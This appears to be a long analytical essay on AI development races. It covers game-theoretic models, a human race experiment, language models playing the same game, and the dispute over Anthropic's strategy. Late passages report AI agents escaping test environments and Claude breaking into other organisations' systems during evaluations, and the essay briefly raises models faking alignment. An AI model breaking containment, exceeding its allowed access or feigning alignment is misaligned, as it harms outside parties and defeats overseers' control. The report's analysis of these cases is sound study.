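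The critical size also matters for policy on computing power and other resources. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, because developers have enough resources to work on safety as well as capability. The University of Chicago Harris School article describes two other ways to make the race safer in the model. A firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly can lead its competitors to slow down too, and a cautious public project can have a similar effect.

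However, more competitors may not mean more danger. A year earlier, one of the three economists had modeled competitors who engage in an unsafe activity that threatens everyone's survival if it passes an unknown threshold. That paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), finds that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and that adding more makes them less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. Breaking up or merging AI companies could therefore have opposite effects on safety depending on which model is closer to the truth, and nobody has calibrated either one well enough to say.

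### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

A common objection is that AI development isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because no sane developer would want to win a race that is likely to kill it. This is partly right, since a shared loss above 20 in the RAND game from the first section turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

Armstrong and colleagues' model contains a similar effect, which is easy to miss because they fix the value of a disaster at 0. Suppose winning is worth *W*, a rival's safe win is worth *L*, and a disaster is worth *D*. On the model's scale, enmity is then (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*), so making the disaster worse lowers enmity. With *W* = 100, *L* = 20 and *D* = −60, enmity is 0.5, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.4, as before. With *D* = −300, enmity falls to 0.2 and the same leader takes complete precautions.

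But the formula also implies that two exactly equal teams choose no safety at all, however terrible the disaster. If both took some precautions, either could turn an even chance of winning into a certain win by cutting its own slightly. This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead always wins. Solving Emery-Xu and colleagues' version for two rivals that know they are equally capable gives a safety level of 2/(*em*), again capped at 1. When decisiveness is 10, safety is 0.4 at an enmity of 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 1 at an enmity of 0.2. When decisiveness is 100, safety is only 0.1 even at the lower enmity. So fear of a shared catastrophe restrains developers in these models, but it does so least when they are close together and a small lead is decisive.

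Tan argues that a shared catastrophe may not deter a race at all, no matter how large it is. In the RAND game, this is true when A is certain that B will go fast. If the shared loss is *c*, A then gets 40 − *c* by being careful and 60 − *c* by going fast. Going fast is better by 20 whatever *c* is, because A suffers the catastrophe either way. The catastrophe can deter A only if A thinks B might hold back. If A puts the chance of that at *p*, being careful is better when *p* is greater than 20/*c*. With a loss of 30, A would have to think the chance was more than two-thirds, but with a loss of 200, anything above 10 percent would be enough.

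The objection therefore weakens the case that a race is inevitable, but developers can still get stuck in the equilibrium where both go fast. Firms above Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical market size are in much the same position, since each would prefer that nobody built AGI but none gains by being the only one to stop. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner would gain. If so, the numbers here overstate the temptation to go fast.

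### People in a race experiment

In models, developers calculate their best response, but people often don't. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants online, and 340 completed the experiment.

Each participant played a company in a race against one other. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, which the two split if they tied.

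A winner who had played Unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The loser kept its smaller earnings and faced no risk of a setback.

The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often with a 90 percent cap than with a 60 percent cap, but the two groups behaved almost identically. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. People in the 10 percent treatment, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe more often than people in the other two treatments, by about a third of a standard deviation.

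The rules of the game may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also plays Safe throughout ties and gets 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with a setback risk of only one-ninth of the cap. This player earns about 103 units on average with a 60 percent cap and about 99 with a 90 percent cap. One unsafe move therefore raised a player's average earnings in either treatment, provided that the rival kept playing Safe.

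In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions, people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient was 0.607, which multiplies the odds by about 1.8 and would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65 percent. This estimate applies to players who had just chosen Safe themselves, so the pattern looks like the step-by-step undercutting that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

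The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (the coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296, *p* = 0.048). But the effect was not statistically significant when the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the regression. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate reversed, and those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

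Even the effect of the rival's last move depends on the statistical method. In a second regression, which gave each pair of players its own baseline, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. The larger estimate may therefore partly reflect pairs in which both players were risk-takers from the start. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these results as associations, not causal effects. Copying a rival's risk-taking is the better supported of the two effects. A follow-up could test it directly by having a scripted opponent play Unsafe at random times.

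### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, a team that included both researchers published a comparison of how seven language models and the human participants played the first five rounds of this game (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse*).

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
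| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Human participants | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People ranged from almost always choosing Safe to almost always choosing Unsafe, while most of the models fell within a narrow range. Claude Opus 5 also reacted to the cap far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe in nearly every decision with the cap at 10 percent and in almost none at 90 percent.

GPT-5.4-nano's average came closest to the human rate, but its opponent's last move did little to predict its next one. For people, the opponent's last move was by far the best predictor. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more cautious than people overall, but resembled them in this respect.

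Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20 percent of decisions when leading or tied for the lead and in 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time regardless of its position. Neither model's rate of Unsafe choices rose or fell steadily as the number of players grew. Because the payoffs changed along with the number of players, these races can't resolve the economic models' conflicting predictions about extra competitors.

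The wording of the prompt mattered more than the state of the race. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models also may not have fully understood the game. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The researchers didn't report the same check for the seven models in the main comparison, most of which were small or fast versions. These results are a reason to distrust simulated AI races in which language models play the companies, since the prompt's wording can largely determine the outcome.

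Neither experiment lets players disagree about whose method is safe. Both players know the formula for the setback, and it applies equally to their unsafe moves, so neither can believe that their own fast development is safer than a rival's slow development. The setback also falls only on the player who makes the unsafe move, so a player's only reason to fear a rival's recklessness is that the rival might win the prize. To study a safety dispute, researchers would have to make the loss fall on both players and give each different evidence about which side is more likely to cause it.

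## Racing because the rival's method looks less safe

In a safety dispute, each developer can see its own speed as a safety measure. Tan built a short model of this idea, in which a disaster harms both developers and each can have its own opinion about whose system would cause one. He mainly has two countries in mind, but the arithmetic is the same for two companies.

### When both developers judge the risk alike

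The race ends when one developer, the leader, deploys its system at a cost of *I*. With probability *p* the system is safe and the leader collects a prize worth *V*. Otherwise there is a disaster, and the leader and the follower each lose *D*. Tan expects AGI to be close to winner-takes-all, so suppose the follower gets none of the prize. The expected payoffs are then:

leader: *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

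follower: −(1 − *p*)*D*

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − *p*)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when A compares leading with following. A prefers to lead whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the cost is 10, the damage is 100, the chance of success is 0.6 and the prize is 30. The leader expects 18 − 40 − 10 = −32 and the follower expects −40, so leading is better by 8. If the damage is 1,000, the payoffs are −392 and −400, and leading is still better by 8.

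Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that holds back can expect to survive. Its payoff from holding back is therefore about zero, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. A developer that holds back would still be harmed by a disaster its rival caused.

A will lead once the prize exceeds what Tan calls the preemption threshold, *I*/*p*, which is about 17 in this example. But leading has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds the survival threshold, (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*, which is about 83. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a developer there deploys its system even though it expects to end up worse off. He finds that making the deployer liable or sharing the prize could close this region.

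Raising the damage from 100 to 1,000 moves the survival threshold from 83 to 683 and leaves the preemption threshold at 17. The region therefore grows with the damage, as Tan concludes, but his Proposition 3 has a sign error. It defines the region's size as the preemption threshold minus the survival threshold, which falls as the damage rises. The subtraction should be the other way around. Greater damage doesn't make either developer more willing to deploy at this stage, but it means more of the deployments they would make anyway aren't worth the risk.

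Even the survival threshold is too low for society, because a leader who uses it ignores the follower's loss. A planner who counted both companies' losses would wait for a prize of 150, and one who also counted losses to everyone else would wait even longer.

These results depend on what A thinks will happen if it doesn't lead. If neither company deploys, both get zero, which is better than −32 or −40. Tan omits that outcome because he assumes the race is already under way and that B will deploy if A doesn't.

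### The saviour premium

Now suppose A believes that its own system has a chance *p* of being safe and that B's has a lower chance, *r*. If A leads, the risk of disaster is 1 − *p*. If A follows, B's system is the one that runs, and the risk is 1 − *r*. The expected losses no longer cancel, and A's gain from leading becomes:

*pV* − *I* + *D*(*p* − *r*)

The last term is the saviour premium, the extra reason to deploy first that comes from believing one's own method safer than the rival's.

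Suppose the cost is still 10 and the damage 100, but the prize is zero, so A has nothing to gain commercially. A puts its own chance of success at 0.9 and B's at 0.6. If A leads, it pays the cost of 10 and faces a 10 percent chance of losing 100, for an expected payoff of −20. If A follows, it faces a 40 percent chance of losing 100, for an expected payoff of −40. A therefore deploys a system that earns it nothing, to keep B from deploying first. B puts its own chance at 0.9 and A's at 0.6, so it reasons the same way.

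If both systems really have a 0.6 chance of being safe, leading is worth −50 and following −40. Racing lowers the winner's payoff by 10 and leaves the risk at 40 percent, the same as if the rival had won. Both companies would have got zero if neither had deployed.

The effect of greater damage now depends on how A compares the two methods. The table shows A's gain from leading when the prize is zero.

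| A's estimate of its own chance of success | A's estimate of B's | Gain if damage is 100 | Gain if damage is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | +20 | +290 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −10 | −10 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | −40 | −310 |

A developer that thinks its rival is safer has a strong reason to let the rival go first, and the reason gets stronger as the stakes rise. A real difference in safety between two methods therefore doesn't cause a race by itself. Suppose both companies agreed that A's chance was 0.9 and B's was 0.6. With damage of 100, B would be content to follow at any prize below 67. A would then have no need to deploy early to stop B from going first, and could wait until deploying was worthwhile in its own right. At prizes below 67, both companies hurry because they disagree about safety.

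Racing also takes very little disagreement. When the prize is zero, A leads if the difference between the two chances exceeds *I*/*D*, which is 10 percentage points when the damage is 100 and 1 point when it is 1,000. The developers most worried about catastrophe therefore need the least confidence in their own superiority to race. Tan connects this result with the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several independent actors tends to go ahead.

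A's gain from leading depends only on the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. A gains as much when the chances are 40 percent for its own system and 10 percent for B's as when they are 90 and 60. In the first case, A would be releasing a system that it expected to cause a disaster, on the grounds that B's was even more likely to.

A developer that believes in its own method also expects more profit from leading. With a prize of 100 and damage of 100, A's expected gain from leading is 50 if it gives both methods a 0.6 chance of working, and 110 if it raises its own method's chance to 0.9. Half of the extra 60 is saviour premium, and the other half is additional expected profit. If the prize is very large compared with the damage, A races with or without the premium.

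Tan expects that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will do little to stop such a race, because the prize for winning remains. An accident also leaves the premium unchanged if it lowers A's opinion of both methods equally, and raises the premium if A blames B's method. OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke out of a test environment, which is some evidence against Tan's prediction, though the pause was temporary and involved only one company.

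Besides Musk, Tan cites the chief executives Dario Amodei and Sam Altman as real cases of this reasoning. He reads Amodei as arguing that Anthropic must be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Altman fits less well because his concern, as Tan describes it, is that an authoritarian state might control AGI, which could happen even if the system were perfectly safe.

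### Where the calculation can fail

A might be right that its method is safer. If A's chance of success really is 0.9 and B's is 0.6, and one of them is certain to deploy, everyone is better off if A does. But B is equally convinced that its own method is safer, and hurries just as much. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk of failure is 25 percent, compared with 10 percent if B had left deployment to A.

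Leading can still be the better choice for A if it allows for the possibility that it is wrong. Suppose the prize is zero and the only alternative to A's view is that both methods have a 0.6 chance of success. Leading is then better if A is more than one-third confident in its own view. If the alternative is instead that the two methods' chances of success are the reverse of what A believes, A needs to be more than two-thirds confident. Developers who admit that they might be mistaken usually have the first, milder error in mind, and allowing for it hardly reduces their incentive to race.

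Waiting can also change the answer. In Tan's model, the chance of success is 1 − *e*^(−λ*t*), where *t* is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of learning, so each additional year improves safety by less than the year before. If λ is about 0.69 per year, the chance of failure halves every year, from 50 percent after one year to 25 percent after two and 12.5 percent after three.

Suppose A has reached the two-year mark, where its risk is 25 percent, and thinks B's is 50 percent. With damage of 100, and ignoring the cost and the prize, launching now means an expected loss of 25. Waiting another year reduces that to 12.5 if B holds off, but raises it to 50 if B launches at once. A should therefore wait if it thinks the chance of B launching at once is below one-third. To justify hurrying, A needs a reason to think that B is about to launch, as well as a low opinion of B's method.

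Tan compares leading and following at a single moment and leaves the question of when best to deploy for later work. In his formula, every method also becomes almost perfectly safe if its developer waits long enough. But in a safety dispute, A may believe that no amount of work will make B's method safe, so B's promise to take another year would do little to reassure A.

The calculation also leaves out anything the follower could do to reduce the expected loss. Suppose A lets B go first but keeps a team ready to contain any failure, which halves the damage. A's expected loss from following is then 0.4 × 50 = 20, the same as from leading. It would also be 20 if A instead gave B safety techniques that raised B's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8. Either option would remove A's reason to race in this example, although B may well refuse techniques that it considers worse than its own.

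Tan excludes these options by assuming that the first AGI gives its owner overwhelming dominance. That could be true in the last stage of a race to build a decisive system, but it fits the present poorly. Companies now release models repeatedly, and the one in second place can still do research, publish warnings and win back customers.

### The "race to the top"

Seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, according to former employees who spoke to Nolan for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Some of these former employees also cited personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei.

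Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", meaning that if Anthropic shows that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, its competitors will have to match its safety standards. In October 2026 he defended the strategy in a public reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei writes that the forces behind the strategy are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier".

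This differs from the saviour premium, which is a reason to finish ahead of B while B's chance of success stays the same. Amodei also wants to raise B's chance. If a race to the top did that, the gap between the two methods would narrow, gradually removing one of Anthropic's reasons to stay ahead.

The main drawback of joining the race is that another strong competitor can speed everyone up. Suppose that if A stays out, B deploys with a 40 percent chance of disaster. If A joins, each has an even chance of finishing first, but the competition leaves both with a year less for safety work and doubles their risks, to 20 percent for A and 80 percent for B. The average risk is then 50 percent, which is worse than if A had stayed out. But if A's example also halves B's risk, to 40 percent, the average falls to 30 percent. With these numbers, A's own carefulness justifies joining only if A also gets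 B to act more safely.

Amodei's evidence is mostly about what Anthropic has given up. His list includes:

- support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers, at a time when regulation was politically unpopular
- strict filters against biological misuse
- a delay to its Mythos model
- a clash with the US Department of War
- a refusal to sell to companies based in China
- a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund

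Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced the company's hand in several cases.

The sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, but most of them provide little evidence about whether competitors became safer as a result. SB 53 is the strongest evidence of that on the list, because it also binds competitors. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing it and argued for a stronger version.

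Calvin's criticisms included $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law. They also included Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which is close to the saviour premium in plain English. Amodei answered that the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business, but conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill and the remark better.

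Amodei defended another item, a change to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic requires as its models become more capable. The new version drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. He said the company needed the flexibility. The saviour premium predicts this change, since a company that stops alone hands the lead to rivals it considers less safe, but a company that cared only about revenue would have made the same change.

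Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also argues from outside the companies for wanting a cautious company in front. He would prefer a long global pause, but he wants a backup plan in case governments don't agree to one. In his plan, the leading safety-minded companies stop together just short of superintelligence and "burn the lead", spending whatever lead time they have over less careful rivals on alignment research, with help from very advanced AI. SURA is his abbreviation for the view that a company must stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He objects that this view includes no plan for what happens if everyone else keeps racing. He calls his own plan dangerous and says he can't think of a better one for a world without a pause.

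A lead helps in this plan only if it is long enough. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique on LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use for safety work. If a year of work halves the chance of failure, as in the earlier example, a month would reduce a 25 percent risk only to about 23.6 percent, while six months would reduce it to about 17.7 percent. Alexander could reply that a month of research by near-superintelligent systems may achieve far more than a month of research does now. That is possible, but the safety of those same systems would be in doubt.

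### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and is making a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the campaign.

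In *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, Constantin (2026) reports the nonprofit's charges that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage; that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause; and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit, said that people who disagree about almost everything else had united against a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The same objection applies to the saviour premium in general, because any developer can conclude that it should win, and its sincerity doesn't make that conclusion safer to act on.

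*AISN #86*, the nonprofit's newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. This mixture shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but the signatories may not share a view of the risk. For example, someone who wants faster AI may sign mainly because they dislike Anthropic's support for regulation.

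The signatories and Amodei disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. The preamble describes Anthropic's rivals as racing too, and singles out Anthropic because the company presents itself as a safety company. The signatories don't claim that Anthropic's methods are worse than its competitors'. A system with a 90 percent chance of being safe is much better than one with a 60 percent chance, but it would still be absurd to call it safe.

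Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The most careful developer can also be the most likely to cause a disaster if it is the most likely to finish first. Suppose developer A has a 90 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent risk of disaster if it wins, while developer B has a 10 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent risk. The chance of a disaster caused by A is then 9 percent, compared with 4 percent for B. Replacing A with B would still raise the total risk, but slowing both down could greatly reduce it.

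The most important disagreement is probably the one Mowshowitz identifies, over how hard the problem is. He thinks Anthropic's approach is good if the problem is hard but solvable by a company that cares about safety and operates well. If the problem is much harder, he considers the outlook grim no matter who leads. In that case, being the best developer matters much less than getting all developers to stop.

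### Evidence that would favour either side

The race-to-the-top claim is that Anthropic changes what its competitors do, so the most useful evidence would be a dated record of safety practices across the industry. Researchers could note when each company adopted a practice, what it cost, and whether a law or a customer already required it. Interviews with the decision-makers would help separate imitation from coincidence. CA23 says that Anthropic has "probably" improved some of its competitors' practices, which is a notable concession from a critic but not a measurement. The record should also cover influence in the wrong direction, which would include other companies weakening their commitments to pause after Anthropic weakened its own.

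Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race is harder to establish, because nobody can observe the same industry without Anthropic. Internal documents would be the best source. If they showed that competitors had launched models earlier or cut tests short in response to Claude releases, the case for Anthropic developing frontier models would be considerably weaker.

A company's support for rules that bind everyone, itself included, is also informative. Soares (writing on LessWrong as So8res, 2026) argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that a developer which builds superintelligence because it can't stop the race must do everything it can "to *change the circumstances*". He doesn't claim to know whether building it is ever right on those terms.

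Amodei has taken at least one step of this kind. In a September 2026 essay he called for pacing, or slowing the development of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, objects that the companies kept releasing stronger models after agreeing with him. A few weeks of releases are weak evidence, since the companies had probably trained those models already. A developer can also consistently want a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone. The leaked draft bill is more troubling. Calvin says that under the bill the federal government would have found it very hard to block a dangerous system, while Mowshowitz found the bill stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others.

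The saviour premium also allows a more direct test of a developer's motives. A developer that races because its method is safer should be willing to follow when a rival's method is safer, and more willing the higher it thinks the stakes are. Anthropic, or any company that makes this argument, could publish in advance the findings that would persuade it to let a named competitor go first. If it then received such findings and kept racing, outsiders would know that safety was not its main reason for racing.

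## Several developers, each trusting its own method

Tan's developers race because they want the prize or fear what a rival will release. But even developers with neither motive will deploy too often if each decides alone, because any one of them can act and the one with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome for everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. In their model, several people who care only about the common good consider the same initiative. Each person's estimate of its value is the true value plus a random error, and each acts if their estimate is above zero.

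Suppose deploying an AI system is truly worth −1, and each developer's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A developer deploys by mistake if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16 percent of the time. With five developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 percent, so at least one deploys by mistake about 58 percent of the time. The average estimate is still −1, but the highest of the five is on average about +0.16.

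This can happen even if none of the five developers is greedy, careless or biased. If each also overrated its own method by half a point, the chance of a mistaken deployment would rise to 84 percent.

The original model assumes that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. In a safety dispute, each developer is judging a different method. The calculation still holds if all five methods are truly worth −1 and the developers' errors are independent. If the developers rely on the same flawed test, their errors will be correlated and the curse will be weaker. If their errors are identical, five developers are no more likely to deploy by mistake than one.

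Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the curse, but I think it is an additional pressure, because it can lead a developer to deploy even when its own estimate is below zero.

One historical case that Bostrom and colleagues describe involves both pressures. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and at first vowed to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because Germany was probably working on a bomb. His disclosure to colleagues set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

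### Sharing, voting and vetoes

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. One way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before deciding. But AI companies keep much of their evidence secret, and people often still disagree after a full discussion.

A developer can also set a higher threshold for deploying. To choose it, the developer considers how reliable its estimate would be if every other developer had decided against deploying, as a careful bidder at an auction allows for the chance that the winner has overpaid. In an example where good and bad initiatives are equally common, the best threshold is 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four. With four developers and a deployment worth −1, a threshold of 1 reduces the chance of a mistaken deployment from 50 percent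 to 9 percent. Developers can do this without communicating, though it works best if they all do it.

Another remedy is to let the group decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person choose, would remove the group's bias towards acting. The table compares several rules for five developers, using the same errors as before.

| Rule | Chance of deploying a system worth −1 | Chance of not deploying a system worth +1 |
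|---|---|---|
| Any one can deploy | 58% | 0.01% |
| One arbitrary developer decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All act on their average estimate | 1% | 1% |
| Any one can veto | 0.01% | 58% |

Giving every developer a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic developer then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If good and bad systems are equally common, a veto is better than a majority vote only for someone who thinks deploying a bad system is at least 18 times as bad as blocking a good one. Many people would accept that ratio for a shared catastrophe. A veto does less harm if a blocked developer can return with better evidence. However, a company could use its veto to protect its market.

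Developers would also have to agree on who gets to vote. If only those able to act can vote, the result may lean towards optimism, because some people will have judged the initiative harmful and so never developed the ability to carry it out. Such a vote would exclude AI researchers who chose not to build frontier models because they thought them too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that a participant who plans to go ahead regardless of the result should have a vote.

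Scientists have managed this kind of restraint at least once. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. AI companies would probably have more to lose by waiting than those scientists did.

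The main objection to deferring to a group is that much progress has come from people who defied one. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, notes that people often invoke the curse when they want to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that in the past the curse may have usefully offset too much deference to authority. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to launch, so they seem much less likely to need that correction.

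### When methods fail together

The risk depends not only on errors in the developers' judgement but also on whether their methods fail independently or together. Suppose A's method and B's each carry a 10 percent chance of a shared catastrophe, and both companies deploy. If the methods fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. If they always fail together, it is 10 percent. With five such methods, the chance is 41 percent if they fail independently and still 10 percent if they always fail together.

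Correlated failure, the tendency of two methods to be safe or unsafe together, lowers the risk when a single failure is enough to ruin everyone. If instead exactly one of the two methods is unsafe and nobody knows which, using both guarantees a disaster, while picking one at random gives a 50 percent chance of avoiding it.

But correlation increases risk when only one method needs to work. The chance that both methods fail is 1 percent if they are independent and 10 percent if they always fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) apply this to several safeguards on one system in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. Ten perfectly correlated ones would all fail together 10 percent of the time, so the other nine would add no protection beyond the first.

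Variety can also help when developers deploy separately, if the first failure is survivable and the other developers learn from it. In the two-method example, replacing identical methods with independent ones raises the chance of at least one accident by 9 percentage points and lowers the chance that no method works by the same amount. Variety is therefore worthwhile if having no working method would be worse than one accident. This assumes that the developer whose method failed is willing to switch to its rival's.

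In July 2026, one developer learned from another's survivable failure. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic urged other laboratories to run similar checks, and in September it reported a fourth incident.

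The lesson was mostly about containing models during tests. OpenAI's agents exploited an unknown software flaw, while Claude used an internet connection left open by mistake, so the incidents did little to show whose training method was safer. The same outside partner built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's incidents, so companies with very different training methods could still fail together if they shared a supplier.

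### How different the methods really are

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques, or ways of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques need few extra resources and fit easily into current training. In one, people rate a model's answers; in another, a second AI rates them against written principles; and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Five of the conditions might defeat all three. For example, a model might learn early to fake good behaviour, or judging an answer might be nearly as hard as producing it.

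Techniques with different weaknesses tend to cost more or produce less capable systems. An example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on argument rather than experiments measuring how often the techniques fail together.

If they are right, rival methods may differ less than a public dispute suggests. Anthropic and Microsoft disagree about what a training document should tell a model about itself, but either document could fail if a model only pretended to accept its training.

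Some evidence suggests that models from different companies make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

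*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, though on different questions. These studies measured ordinary mistakes, which may be correlated partly because some wrong answers are tempting to everyone. The results make correlated safety failures more plausible but can't show how common they would be.

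### A two-period race

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask how correlation affects the decision to launch. In their model, two firms each have a new AI system that is unsafe with probability λ. Each firm can deploy in the first period or spend that period testing and decide in the second. The rules are:

- A safe system earns a profit in every period it is on the market, and firms that deploy together split the market equally.
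- An unsafe system causes a disaster, and its owner pays a liability. Deployment is reversible, so the owner can then withdraw the system and avoid further losses.
- A firm that deploys a safe system first keeps a share *k* of the market, which is more than half, if its rival arrives later.
- A private test never raises a false alarm, but it catches an unsafe system only with probability β.

The correlation between the two systems' safety, ρ, ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The chance that both are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), which rises with ρ.

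Suppose each system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe system earns 100 per period if it has the whole market, and an unsafe one incurs a liability of 100. A firm that deploys first keeps 90 percent of the market, and the test is perfect. Deploying alone in the first period loses 10 on average, since 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100 = −10. Both firms would do better if both tested before deploying. The table gives their expected payoffs over the two periods.

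| First-period choices | Unrelated safety | Identical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 34.9 each | 22.5 each |
| One deploys, the other waits | 33.0 for the first, 26.8 for the other | 30.5 for the first, 4.5 for the other |
| Both deploy | 29.9 each | 17.5 each |

With identical safety, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and each firm gets a payoff of 17.5 instead of 22.5. With unrelated safety, it is a coordination game, but both firms can still end up deploying early because each does better by doing so once its rival has decided to. Choi and colleagues call that outcome a race driven by the "fear of missing out".

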